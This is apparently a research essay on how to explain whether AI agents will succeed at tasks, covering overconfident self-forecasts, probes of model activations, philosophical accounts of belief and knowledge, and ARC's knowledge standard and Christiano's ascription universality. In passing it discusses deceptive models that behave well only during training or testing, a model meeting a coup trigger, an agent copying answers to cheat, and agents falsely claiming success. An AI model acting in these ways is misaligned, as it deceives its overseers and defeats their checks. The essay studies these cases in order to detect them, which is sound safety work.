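On one task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance that they would complete it, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The problem with explaining only a model's forecast is that even a perfect explanation of both forecasts would not reveal which model could do the task.

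Newer agents still overestimate their own performance. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, each model read the log of its own attempt and predicted its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The prompt stated that the hidden cases were separate from those available during development, but where the two sets differed by design, the agents expected only 27% of the actual gap between their scores on them. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) followed eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out tasks through a body. Before they started, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they went, but the forecasts were still too high at the end.

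An agent that completes more tasks is not necessarily better at reporting its failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger one, which used the model qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks. It claimed success 331 times, was right in 80.7% of those cases, and never reported failure. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113 tasks and was right in only 44.9% of its 214 claims of success, but it reported failure 142 times.

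People misjudge themselves too. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), people did simulated office work and then scored their own workdays. Their scores were 27 points too high on average and were unrelated to how well they had done. So a model's overconfidence does not prove that it lacks beliefs.

An analyst can correct for the overconfidence, but the result is no longer the model's own forecast. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence helps to rank tasks but can't be used as a probability until someone recalibrates it. Recalibration can work very well on average. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and the success rate among forecasts of similar confidence. For GPT's reviews of finished work, a standard statistical correction cut this error from 0.42 to 0.01. The corrected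 number is closer to measured success because the correction uses the record of which tasks succeeded.

### What the activations encode

A model's stated forecast is an output like any other, and training may have taught the model to sound confident. Researchers have therefore looked for a better forecast in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They usually use a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of activations into a prediction.

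Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from just before a model began its answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 72.4% of the time when it gave its single most likely answer, and a probe separated its successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.84. For GPT-OSS-20B, they took the majority answer from five attempts. More reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe could not detect. Reasoning may also make the outcome depend more on what happens after the model starts writing.

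Probes often indicate whether an answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model on questions about future events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Over 3,020 answers, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes nearly halved the calibration error on factual recall and logical reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

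People may interpret such results as evidence that the model contains an estimate of its real chances of being correct but doesn't report it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probe's output as an internal accuracy signal and steers the model's stated confidence to match it.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show what a model expects, because a probe trained on the model's results can always pick up facts from those results. The calculator agent's activations must differ between multiplications and divisions, since it writes different expressions for them. A probe trained on the agent's record would therefore learn to predict a 95% chance of a right answer for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions. The probe would be perfectly calibrated, but the agent treats every calculator result as correct and would predict 95% for both. The probe would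 have used the researchers' record of right and wrong answers to learn that divisions often fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes even predicted how hard students had found a problem more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate.

There is more reason to call a signal the model's own expectation if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies when a model declines to answer. Activations just before the answer contained information about two largely independent measures of confidence, the model's stated confidence and a calibrated measure. They were much less informative about whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.59). After controlling for both confidence measures, the remaining information about correctness was almost useless for predicting when the model would decline (AUROC 0.51). So the model seems to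 have something like a prediction of its own success, which affects what it does and is distinct from its actual chance of being right.

A model can also contain information that doesn't guide its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe detected the replacement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But among problems with a wrong earlier answer, the probe was nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would also be wrong. The models' stated confidence clustered at two extreme values, and the error rates at the two were indistinguishable. The probe's success shows that the models' activations differed when an earlier answer had been replaced, but it doesn't show that the models believed something had gone wrong.

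### When a model can be said to believe something

Some sceptics think that the question rests on a mistake. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and as a by-product humans came to track the truth about some things. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track the truth. They leave open whether it has done so, and set four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

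- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

A representation can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree. The second is harder to meet than it sounds. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes therefore hadn't found a general marker of truth.

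A model's prediction of its own success is hard to judge by the first standard, accuracy, because researchers look for beliefs by starting with subjects where the model is probably right, and models are often wrong about their own chances. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on every subject, so a model could have a mistaken belief about its own abilities. But the analyst would first have to find out how the model represents beliefs on other subjects, then interpret its forecasts of success the same way.

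*Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a false belief is defective, but not every false representation is. A person can imagine a working calculator as broken without making a mistake. Finding that a network represents a calculator as broken would therefore not show that it believes the calculator is broken.

A simpler approach defines a model's beliefs by what it says. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition similar to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, in which a language model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things that fit with it, when asked directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models pass such consistency checks more often. Forecasts of success are less consistent. Gemini's average forecast for the same finished work fell from 77% to 62% when the instructions told it to look for bugs. Perhaps the search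 turned up new evidence, but then an analyst has to say which of the two forecasts an explanation should reproduce.

Another school of thought, interpretationism, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if supposing that it does, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different questions to the model, some about probabilities and others about what to do. They then asked whether a single number z, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

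log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)],

where p is the chance that the model says yes, and α and β are fitted separately for each question. β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this, one number could encode almost any behaviour.

Some of the decisions were equivalent. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3. The same threshold applies if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent with a settled belief and no aversion to risk should make the same choice in both.

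The strongest models came close to this. When Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, they typically ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence for trusting what capable models say about their beliefs, at least on one-off questions about a yes-or-no fact. The experiment did not test models' forecasts of their own success.

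Barkan and colleagues come closer to that. They offered models a series of nine coding jobs, chosen so that each model could do about half. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so the decisions were still poor. Because the models acted on their forecasts, the result suggests that the forecasts reflected what they believed. The test is a little generous in judging the decisions rational, because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions.

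Smolin and Wilder admit that none of this has to persuade a philosophical sceptic. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it at least plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence was inconclusive. Their second doubt is that the usual experiments might not measure these correctly even if models do have them. Predicting a model's decisions partly answers this second doubt, since a number that predicts 15 other answers is measuring something about the model. The network itself need not compute that number, and a mechanistic explanation would still have to show how the weights produce it.

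The same model can also hold different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. An analyst who wants to explain predicted success therefore has to specify the conversation and the stage of the task as well as the model.

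With those details fixed, a capable model's expectations can be definite enough to explain. A small network that picks the second-largest number may have no beliefs, although its accuracy is well defined. ARC currently plans to ask what the model could have learned in training, which avoids having to choose an account of belief.

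## Setting the standard at what the model knows

An explanation of the calculator agent's measured success has to include the fact that the calculator multiplies correctly. It could also include that the calculator does so because of how engineers arranged the transistors on its chip, that the transistors switch on and off because of the physics of silicon, and that the calculator fails on half of its divisions because someone made a design mistake. All of these facts contribute to the agent's 85.5% success, and each has its own causes, so an explanation of real success has to stop somewhere.

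David Matolcsi gave an example of how a search for explanations can go too far. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts in its decisions, but knows no theory that connects them. An explanation of its success has to mention both facts. By most standards, the explanation would be better if it derived them from gravity. But a search procedure rewarded for finding this connection might spend its effort rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never had.

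When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to search for an explanation while the model trained, with compute capped at a percentage of what training used. A model can predict how apples fall and how the Moon moves from two separate facts, so the compute needed to train it doesn't limit how much is needed to find the theory that explains both. Matolcsi feared that the search would run out of compute before reaching the parts of the model that could hide deception.

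The plan had little room for extra work. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named finding specific enough explanations as a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bets that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and gives this less than even odds. Even if he is right, the bet does not cover the law of gravity, because training found that apples fall and that the Moon orbits, but not the law that connects them.

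One remedy would be to explain only the model's thinking, not its picture of the world. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could easily separate the two. He also thought that the model's picture of the world sometimes matters for safety. For example, to estimate how often a model will meet a signal to start a coup, an analyst needs to know what the model expects to see once people are using it. The model's thinking may also be full of facts that the model cannot explain, just as humans cannot explain much of their own psychology, so a search for explanations could fail there too.

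ARC's answer was the knowledge standard, under which the explanation should know as much about the outside world as the model does.

### Three readings of the standard

"As much as the model knows" could mean at least three things:

- **Copy:** the explanation uses the model's beliefs about the world and nothing else.
- **Ceiling:** the explanation uses no fact about the world that the model lacks.
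- **Floor:** the explanation is at least as well informed about the real outcome as the model is, and may be better informed.

Copying turns an explanation of success into an explanation of belief. The agent's complete trust in its calculator leads straight back to 95%.

A ceiling has a different effect, because a false belief is not a fact. The agent believes that the calculator divides correctly. Since this is false, the explanation can't use it, but it can't use the truth either, because the agent doesn't have it. That leaves the explanation with nothing to say about how well the calculator divides. If the calculator gets a share r of divisions right, the agent's success rate is

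0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95 × r = 0.76 + 0.19r,

so the explanation can only place the rate between 76% and 95%. To reach 85.5%, it needs to include the fact that r is one half.

Limiting the explanation to what the model knows excludes gravity, as Matolcsi's example seems to require. But it also excludes the calculator's fault rate, which anyone could measure in a few minutes with a list of divisions. The worry about gravity was that finding it would take too much work, and whether the model knows a fact is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find. The limit also makes Matolcsi's two requirements conflict, since the explanation must account for real success but can't use the facts that produced that success.

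With a floor, the explanation can include the fault rate and reach 85.5%. It can also include Newton's theory of gravity but doesn't have to, because someone who takes it as given that apples fall and the Moon orbits can predict the outcome as well as the model can. Both the explanation and the model are still compared with what actually happens, so repeating the model's false beliefs does not make an explanation better informed.

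ARC's recent statements fit the floor best, though not perfectly. In the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC said it hoped to learn facts that would capture at least everything the model could have learned about its environment, and "at least" suggests a floor rather than a ceiling. ARC also said it would like to model roughly the same facts as the AI does, which sounds more like copying. The two remarks are compatible if the floor sets the requirement and the model's own facts are a guide to what is feasible.

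### A test for the floor

The floor can be stated as a test. Let Y be the outcome of a task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let G be the explanation's estimate of the chance of success on that task, and let B be the model's estimate. The explanation passes if

E[Y | G, B] = G.

To apply the test, an analyst groups together tasks that have the same estimate from the explanation and the same forecast from the model. In each group, the share of tasks that succeed should equal the explanation's estimate, whatever the model forecast. If the share also depends on the forecast, the model's forecast contains information about the outcome that the explanation lacks. The test is this report's reconstruction of the knowledge standard, not ARC's definition.

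Suppose first that the agent forecasts a 95% chance of success on every problem but solves only 85.5% of them. An explanation that always gives 85.5% passes, even though it disagrees with the agent every time, because the agent's forecast never varies and so can't improve the estimate. An explanation that copies the agent's 95% fails because that number is too high.

If the agent has learned that divisions are risky, and forecasts 95% for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions, the flat estimate of 85.5% now fails. On problems where the agent forecasts 47.5%, the success rate is 47.5%, so anyone who learned the forecast would abandon the flat estimate. An explanation that gives 95% for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions passes.

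The flat estimate fails even if the agent's numbers are wrong. Suppose the agent forecasts 90% for multiplications and 70% for divisions. Both numbers are wrong, but we can still tell from a 70% forecast that the problem is a division, and divisions succeed 47.5% of the time. The explanation has to distinguish multiplications from divisions, as the agent does, without adopting the agent's numbers.

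The average squared error of each set of estimates shows the difference (lower is better).

| Source of the estimates | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that forecasts 95% for everything | 95% | 0.133 |
| Explanation that gives 85.5% for everything | 85.5% | 0.124 |
| Agent that forecasts 90% for multiplications and 70% for divisions | 86% | 0.100 |
| Explanation that gives 95% for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions | 85.5% | 0.088 |

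The flat explanation has the right average, but it does worse than the agent that vaguely distrusts divisions. An explanation that passes the test cannot do worse than the model on this measure, because passing means that no estimate made from G and B together is better than G, and B is one of those estimates.

A false explanation can pass this test. The earlier false account of the agent, whose two errors cancel, also gives 85.5% for everything, so it passes against the agent that trusts its calculator completely. It fails only against an agent with more information. A list of results copied down afterwards would pass against any model, since it is always right. The test measures how much information an explanation gives about the outcome. To count as mechanistic, an explanation must also derive that outcome from the weights and the facts about the environment.

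Whether an explanation passes also depends on which outcome Y it has to predict. Suppose an agent copies half its answers from the answer file, works out the rest, and gets full marks every time. If Y is the mark, an explanation that always predicts full marks passes without mentioning the file. If Y is whether the agent worked out the answer itself, an explanation that estimates 50% for every problem fails, because the agent knows which answers it copied. An explanation that is supposed to expose cheating therefore has to meet the floor for more than the mark.

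### Ascription universality

Christiano had proposed a more demanding standard of this kind in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He was studying schemes in which people use AI assistance to supervise an AI system, and he wanted to define when the supervisors would understand everything the system understood. He called the property "ascription universality" and stressed that the definition was preliminary.

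He began by rejecting the simplest comparison, which requires the better-informed party to be closer to the truth about every quantity. No one can achieve this, because learning a true fact will almost certainly move some estimates the wrong way. For example, someone who learns that a problem is a division should lower their estimate of the chance that the calculator answers correctly to 47.5%. If the calculator gets that division right, the agent's naive estimate of 95% was closer.

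Christiano's definition relies on an observer's trust instead. Treat a set of beliefs as a table that gives an expected value for every quantity. Let E₁ be the supervisor's beliefs, E₂ the beliefs of the system under supervision, and E the observer's beliefs. From the observer's point of view, E₁ dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is anything the observer might learn about the two tables. "Nice" means roughly that the property is simple to define and that, when it holds, a finite number of entries known to finite precision are enough to establish it. So whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, its best guess about X should equal its best guess of what the supervisor believes about X.

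Suppose the observer learns that the supervisor gives the agent an 85.5% chance of success and that the agent gives itself 95%. If the supervisor's beliefs dominate, the observer should also put the chance at 85.5%. Christiano's condition has the same form as E[Y | G, B] = G, but it must hold for every quantity, and its expectations are the observer's rather than the real success rates.

Christiano also requires the supervisor's beliefs to dominate more than one version of the system's beliefs. He finds out what the supervisor believes by asking it. An arbitrary computation might not answer honestly or at all, so he considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. One is to ask it questions and infer what it would have to believe to give those answers. Another is to suppose that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it thinks a pawn is worth three tempi.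 And if a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 but would have output 0 if that number had been composite, one could say that it knows 113327 is prime. The supervisor "epistemically dominates" a computation if its beliefs dominate those that every reasonable procedure ascribes to the computation.

This avoids the question of what a model really believes, since the supervisor has to do at least as well as every reasonable interpretation. A family of supervisors is ascription universal if every computation has an assigned supervisor that epistemically dominates it. Christiano wanted each supervisor to be only slightly more powerful than its computation, and in the comments he suggested a budget larger by some constant factor. A supervisor might need far more than that if it had to derive gravity to oversee a model that knows only that apples fall.

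One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* objected that an agent's outputs don't determine its beliefs unless the agent is perfectly rational, so Christiano was "prescribing" beliefs rather than ascribing them. Another asked whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEGs has a belief about which format is better. Christiano replied to the second that he wasn't assuming there was a fact about what a system believes. People could ascribe any belief they liked to the converter, because arbitrary beliefs are no harder to dominate. In his view, a computation becomes hard to dominate by doing real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

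That reply also weakens the objection about prescribing beliefs, because no single interpretation has to be correct. But someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

Another objection was that Christiano's equation in effect requires the supervisor to know everything the observer knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number, for example, the supervisor can't know what it is, and the equation fails for that number. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which an observer who knows the supervisor's estimate of X should learn nothing more about X from other facts about the two sets of beliefs. A reply gave a counterexample in which X is one of two quantities. The observer knows which one, while the supervisor knows the size of each but not which of them is X. The supervisor's estimate of X is therefore a compromise between the two sizes, and the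 observer can improve on it by learning what the supervisor believes about the quantity that is X.

Christiano considered judging the supervisor from the viewpoint of someone who knows less. A commenter saw no reason to trust a conclusion that depended on the observer's ignorance. Christiano gave the example of a person who would expect an AI to do good if they didn't know much chemistry. He thought this should reassure the person, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster they could have foreseen. But he also saw the problem as a sign that his definition was deficient.

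Using real success rates instead of an observer's expectations avoids both difficulties. In the calculator case, the explanation has to match what the agent knows, whatever else the analyst knows. However, this method requires someone to see the results. An analyst can count correct answers, but if the cameras always show a diamond in the vault, nobody can use them to count how often the diamond was really there.

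### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later studied a similar condition for heuristic estimators, hypothetical algorithms that estimate the value of a mathematical expression from a set of arguments. One such expression is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. Someone who works out that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. If they then find that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, they should lower it back to 90.

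ARC's principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could foresee. Let H(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y based on a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ contain only some of those arguments. ARC first expressed the principle as

H(H(Y | Π) | Π′) = H(Y | Π′).

In the example, someone who has worked out only the digit for √101 should expect their estimate to still be 90.5, on average, after they work out the next digit. But an estimator could cheat on this version by recognizing questions about its own estimates and giving the required answer, without being sensible about anything else.

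ARC therefore tried a condition that refers to real errors. An estimator f is "X-accurate" over a range of problems if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0.

If the estimator also has the right average, this means its errors are uncorrelated with X. When X is the model's forecast, the test for the knowledge standard implies this condition but is stricter. Suppose an agent forecasts 40%, 60% and 80% on equal thirds of its tasks, and its real success rates on them are 70%, 40% and 70%. An explanation that gives 60% for every task is 10 points too low on the first and last thirds and 20 points too high on the second. Its average is right and its errors are uncorrelated with the agent's forecasts. But it fails the test, because the real success rate is 40% on the tasks where the agent forecasts 60%.

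Even the weaker condition proved too hard to satisfy in general. One of ARC's problems was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean zero from their covariances. The answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables, and some parts of that sum are easy to compute. Linear regression can combine two such partial sums accurately. But ARC proved that a method for finding the right weights in every such case would also solve 3SAT, a logic problem with no known fast algorithm.

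ARC found a different problem with the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but much harder to compute. ARC had three sensible ways to estimate it. The accurate way to combine them could give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, even though the permanent of such a matrix is never negative. A more natural combination avoided this but was not accurate. ARC rejected accuracy as its formal version of the principle and left the question open.

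These results suggest that it might be hard for an explanation to meet the floor even if it contains every fact the model has. With the calculator agent, an analyst can group the problems by forecast and count the successes. An estimator that isn't allowed to count has to work out how the facts combine, which can be intractable even when each fact is simple.

### Knowledge and true belief

The word "knows" affects the standard, because people can know only what is true. As the philosopher Timothy Williamson points out in *Knowledge and belief* (2015), people who once believed the earth was flat did not know it was flat, because it wasn't.

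Knowledge can also disappear without any change inside the person who had it. In Williamson's *A State of Mind* (2000), an assassin has just killed Lincoln, and a well-informed citizen has not yet heard. The citizen still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President but no longer knows it, and can't tell that anything has changed. The calculator agent would lose its knowledge in the same way if someone gave it the calculator that drops the last digit. So an analyst can't find out what a model knows from its weights alone.

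This resolves part of Matolcsi's puzzle. What a model knows depends on what is true, so a standard based on knowledge can't require an explanation to adopt the model's false beliefs. But the agent knows nothing about how often its calculator fails on divisions. An explanation limited to what the agent knows could still only place the agent's success rate between 76% and 95%.

Williamson has also argued that knowledge can explain what people do better than true belief can. McGlynn (2008) retells his example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer raises his risk of being caught. Saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house explains this better than saying only that he had a true belief that there was one. Someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed when the only diamond was in a drawer in the study. His belief that the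 house contained a diamond would have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, describe Williamson as claiming that, in a significant range of cases, what people do correlates more closely with knowing something than with believing it truly without knowing it. They reply that explanations in terms of belief do just as well in the cases he considers.

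A fuller account of the burglar's beliefs supports them. Suppose he saw the owner carry the diamond into the house and concluded that it could be in any room. That belief explains why he kept looking, and would do so equally well if the owner had moved the diamond to a bank that afternoon. In that case, the burglar would not have known that there was a diamond in the house, but he would still have searched all night.

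Magnus and Cohen seem to be right about why the burglar searches, but his beliefs alone can't explain why he finds the diamond. He finds it because it is in the study drawer and he opens the drawer. Saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house implies that there was one to find, but not that he would look in the right place. The best explanation combines what he does with where the diamond is, just as an explanation of the calculator agent's success has to combine the expressions it writes with how the calculator handles them.

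Williamson's example is still a useful warning about true beliefs that rest on false ones. The agent that forecasts 95% for everything is right about multiplications, but only because it believes that the calculator never makes mistakes. When the problems become divisions, it still forecasts 95% and is wrong.

The test for the floor partly separates knowledge from lucky guesses without defining knowledge. Christiano also avoided defining it, writing that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He accepted that a computation would sometimes outdo its supervisor by making an assumption that looked silly but turned out to be right. An explanation doesn't need to match this kind of luck. If an agent chose its forecasts by tossing a coin, some would be close to the truth, but over many tasks they would carry no information about the results, so the test would not require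 the explanation to take them into account.

### Knowledge the model does not use

The test compares an explanation with the model's forecast, so it can miss knowledge that the model doesn't use in its forecast. Suppose the agent's training data included a report that the calculator often fails on divisions. When asked about a particular division, the agent warns that the calculator may get it wrong, but it still forecasts 95% for every problem. An explanation that gives 85.5% for every problem would pass if B were the agent's forecast but fail if B were the agent's answer about the calculator, because that answer distinguishes divisions from multiplications.

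The small models that Goel and colleagues studied had a similar gap between the information in their activations and the information that guided their answers. For safety, unused knowledge may matter more than anything in the forecast. For example, a model that behaves well in training only to get through it may have plans for later that don't affect how it does its training tasks.

This is a reason to let B include everything the model represents, as Christiano's definition does in effect. The explanation wouldn't have to contain all of it. An explanation used only to estimate how well an agent does arithmetic could leave out what the agent knows about Portuguese poetry, because that knowledge wouldn't improve the estimate. If the analyst also wants to estimate how often the agent will do something catastrophic, the explanation has to include any knowledge that bears on that.

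Even this broader floor doesn't cover things that the model doesn't know about itself. Suppose the agent's weights produce a disastrous command whenever a problem contains one particular long number, and that number never came up in training. The agent has no belief about this, so an explanation could include everything the agent knows and still miss it. To find such a failure, an analyst would have to derive the agent's behaviour from its weights.

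### Who decides what the model knows

Christiano said the biggest source of informality in his definition was the question of which ascriptions are reasonable. His rule of thumb was that the ascription should not do the "hard work". Without some rule like this, an analyst could attribute medical knowledge to a random string of digits by inventing a code that turned the digits into correct diagnoses, even though all of that knowledge would be in the code.

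The rule is difficult to apply to neural networks. For example, the probe predicts success rates of 95% for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions, although the agent trusts every result. One analyst might say that the probe only reads rates that the activations contain, and would therefore reject an explanation that gives 85.5% for everything. Another might say that the probe got the rates from the researchers' records, and might accept the same explanation of the same agent.

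Simulations raise the same problem. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagines a program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it, including those that make up two people, Alice and Bob. He assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, although it only simulates atoms. A supervisor would then have to search for rules that connect the atoms with the people. Christiano hoped that this wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation itself.

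When it isn't clear whether an ascription is reasonable, it is safer to include it. An explanation that gives 95% for multiplications and 47.5% for divisions satisfies both analysts. But each extra ascription can add to what the explanation must contain, and a very generous analyst could ascribe so much that the floor would be as hard to meet as deriving gravity.

An analyst who looks only at the finished model can also be too strict. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagines replacing a system that deceives its programmers with a lookup table that gives exactly the same outputs. The table would take the same deceptive actions, but because it does no reasoning, an analyst who studied only its internal workings might find no hidden beliefs and conclude that it was safe. Hubinger thought something similar could happen in practice if a powerful system trained a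 simpler one to imitate it. He proposed considering the beliefs of whatever helped to create the system, including its training process. Christiano agreed that the training process was what mattered, since the table itself would be easy to dominate.

There is another reason ARC now plans to watch training. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an analyst who saw only the finished weights could not work out what the network knew. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording new structure as training adds it.

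The two analysts can also settle their disagreement about the probe by asking what the agent could have learned in training. They then need to decide only whether its training could have taught it that divisions are risky, and not what its activations mean. Training could have taught it this if it practised many divisions with the faulty calculator and received a score for each answer. In that case, the flat estimate of 85.5% falls below the standard, even if the agent still forecasts 95% for everything.

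## Learning the facts about the environment

Nobody can determine the calculator's fault rate from the agent's weights, so an explanation that has to reach 85.5% must get that rate from somewhere else. In its 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC proposed learning such facts from data, much as a machine learning model would, and then deriving the agent's behaviour from its weights, taking those facts as given. The analyst may generalize from samples to learn about the world outside the model, but not about the model itself.

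### From data to a success rate

The target in ARC's scheme is the model's real accuracy. ARC plans to store facts about the environment in the same flexible representations that machine learning already uses, so they need not look like sentences. It would train these representations with a prediction loss, which measures how far guesses about intermediate quantities miss. Intermediate quantities are things that happen on the way to the final result, such as whether the calculator agent's calculator returns the right result for a given expression.

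Squared error will do as an illustration. Let q be the learned chance that the calculator gets a division right, and r the share it really gets right. The average loss is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²,

which is lowest when q = r. With r at one half, the agent's complete trust in the calculator (q = 1) would have a loss of 0.5, while q = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Training therefore moves q to one half whatever the agent believes, because only the calculator's results enter the loss.

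The analyst then takes the learned facts as given and works out what the agent does. The 95% chance of a correct expression should be recoverable from the weights. From the data, the analyst learns that one problem in five is a division and that half of the divisions return a wrong result. Together, these numbers give an 85.5% chance of a correct answer.

Errors in the facts cause errors in the answer. An analyst who tests the calculator on 100 divisions will typically misestimate its rate by four or five percentage points. The total includes that rate multiplied by 0.19 (0.2 × 0.95), so the estimate of the agent's success would be off by a little under one point.

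ARC also needs a way to tell when it has learned enough, and for this it relies on how models learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights to lower the loss, so a model can learn a fact about its environment only if that fact affects the loss. If ARC learned everything about the environment needed to predict the loss, it would therefore know at least everything the model could have learned. If the knowledge standard only sets a minimum, that would satisfy it without anyone having to look for beliefs in the weights.

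The argument works only if "predict the loss" is read broadly. Suppose the agent also has a second calculator that it never uses. An analyst can predict the agent's present loss perfectly without knowing anything about that calculator. But gradient descent depends on how the loss would change if the weights changed, so the analyst also needs the facts that would predict the loss of slightly different agents, including ones that sometimes try the second calculator. The prediction also has to cover all of training, because the agent could have learned about faulty divisions from a report it read while learning to predict text, even if no arithmetic problem ever tested that knowledge.

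Winer describes a similar idea in terms of the training process. Whenever the model learns a fact, ARC wants to add it to the advice that its estimator uses. His examples include the fact that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. If a model's harmful plan depended on chemistry that no human knew, the estimated risk of catastrophe should still reflect it. People have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that everyone knows to be honest, and Winer thinks that is very loosely right.

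### Which facts to take as given

In 2025 Matolcsi doubted that anyone could say which facts an explanation may assume. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason is that a man of that name won the 2008 election, which had economic and political causes, and the chain of causes goes back to the Big Bang. None of that history is in the network, and an explanation of GPT-2 should not have to include it. The explanation can treat the pairing of the two names as an empirical regularity, a pattern that the model learned from its data and that needs no further derivation.

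But an analyst could use the same move to avoid explaining almost anything. They might observe that a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to, call this an empirical regularity too, and stop there. That would defeat the purpose of the explanation, because a deceptive model could show the same pattern. Matolcsi called empirical regularities his biggest fear about finding explanations. He wrote that ARC's hardest discussions often ended with a decision to wait until someone had solved that problem.

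It looked worse in 2025 because ARC also expected to treat some logical facts as regularities, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess, even if nobody can easily derive it. If an explanation may assume this value because it is hard to derive, it is difficult to say why the explanation may not also assume that the model tells the truth.

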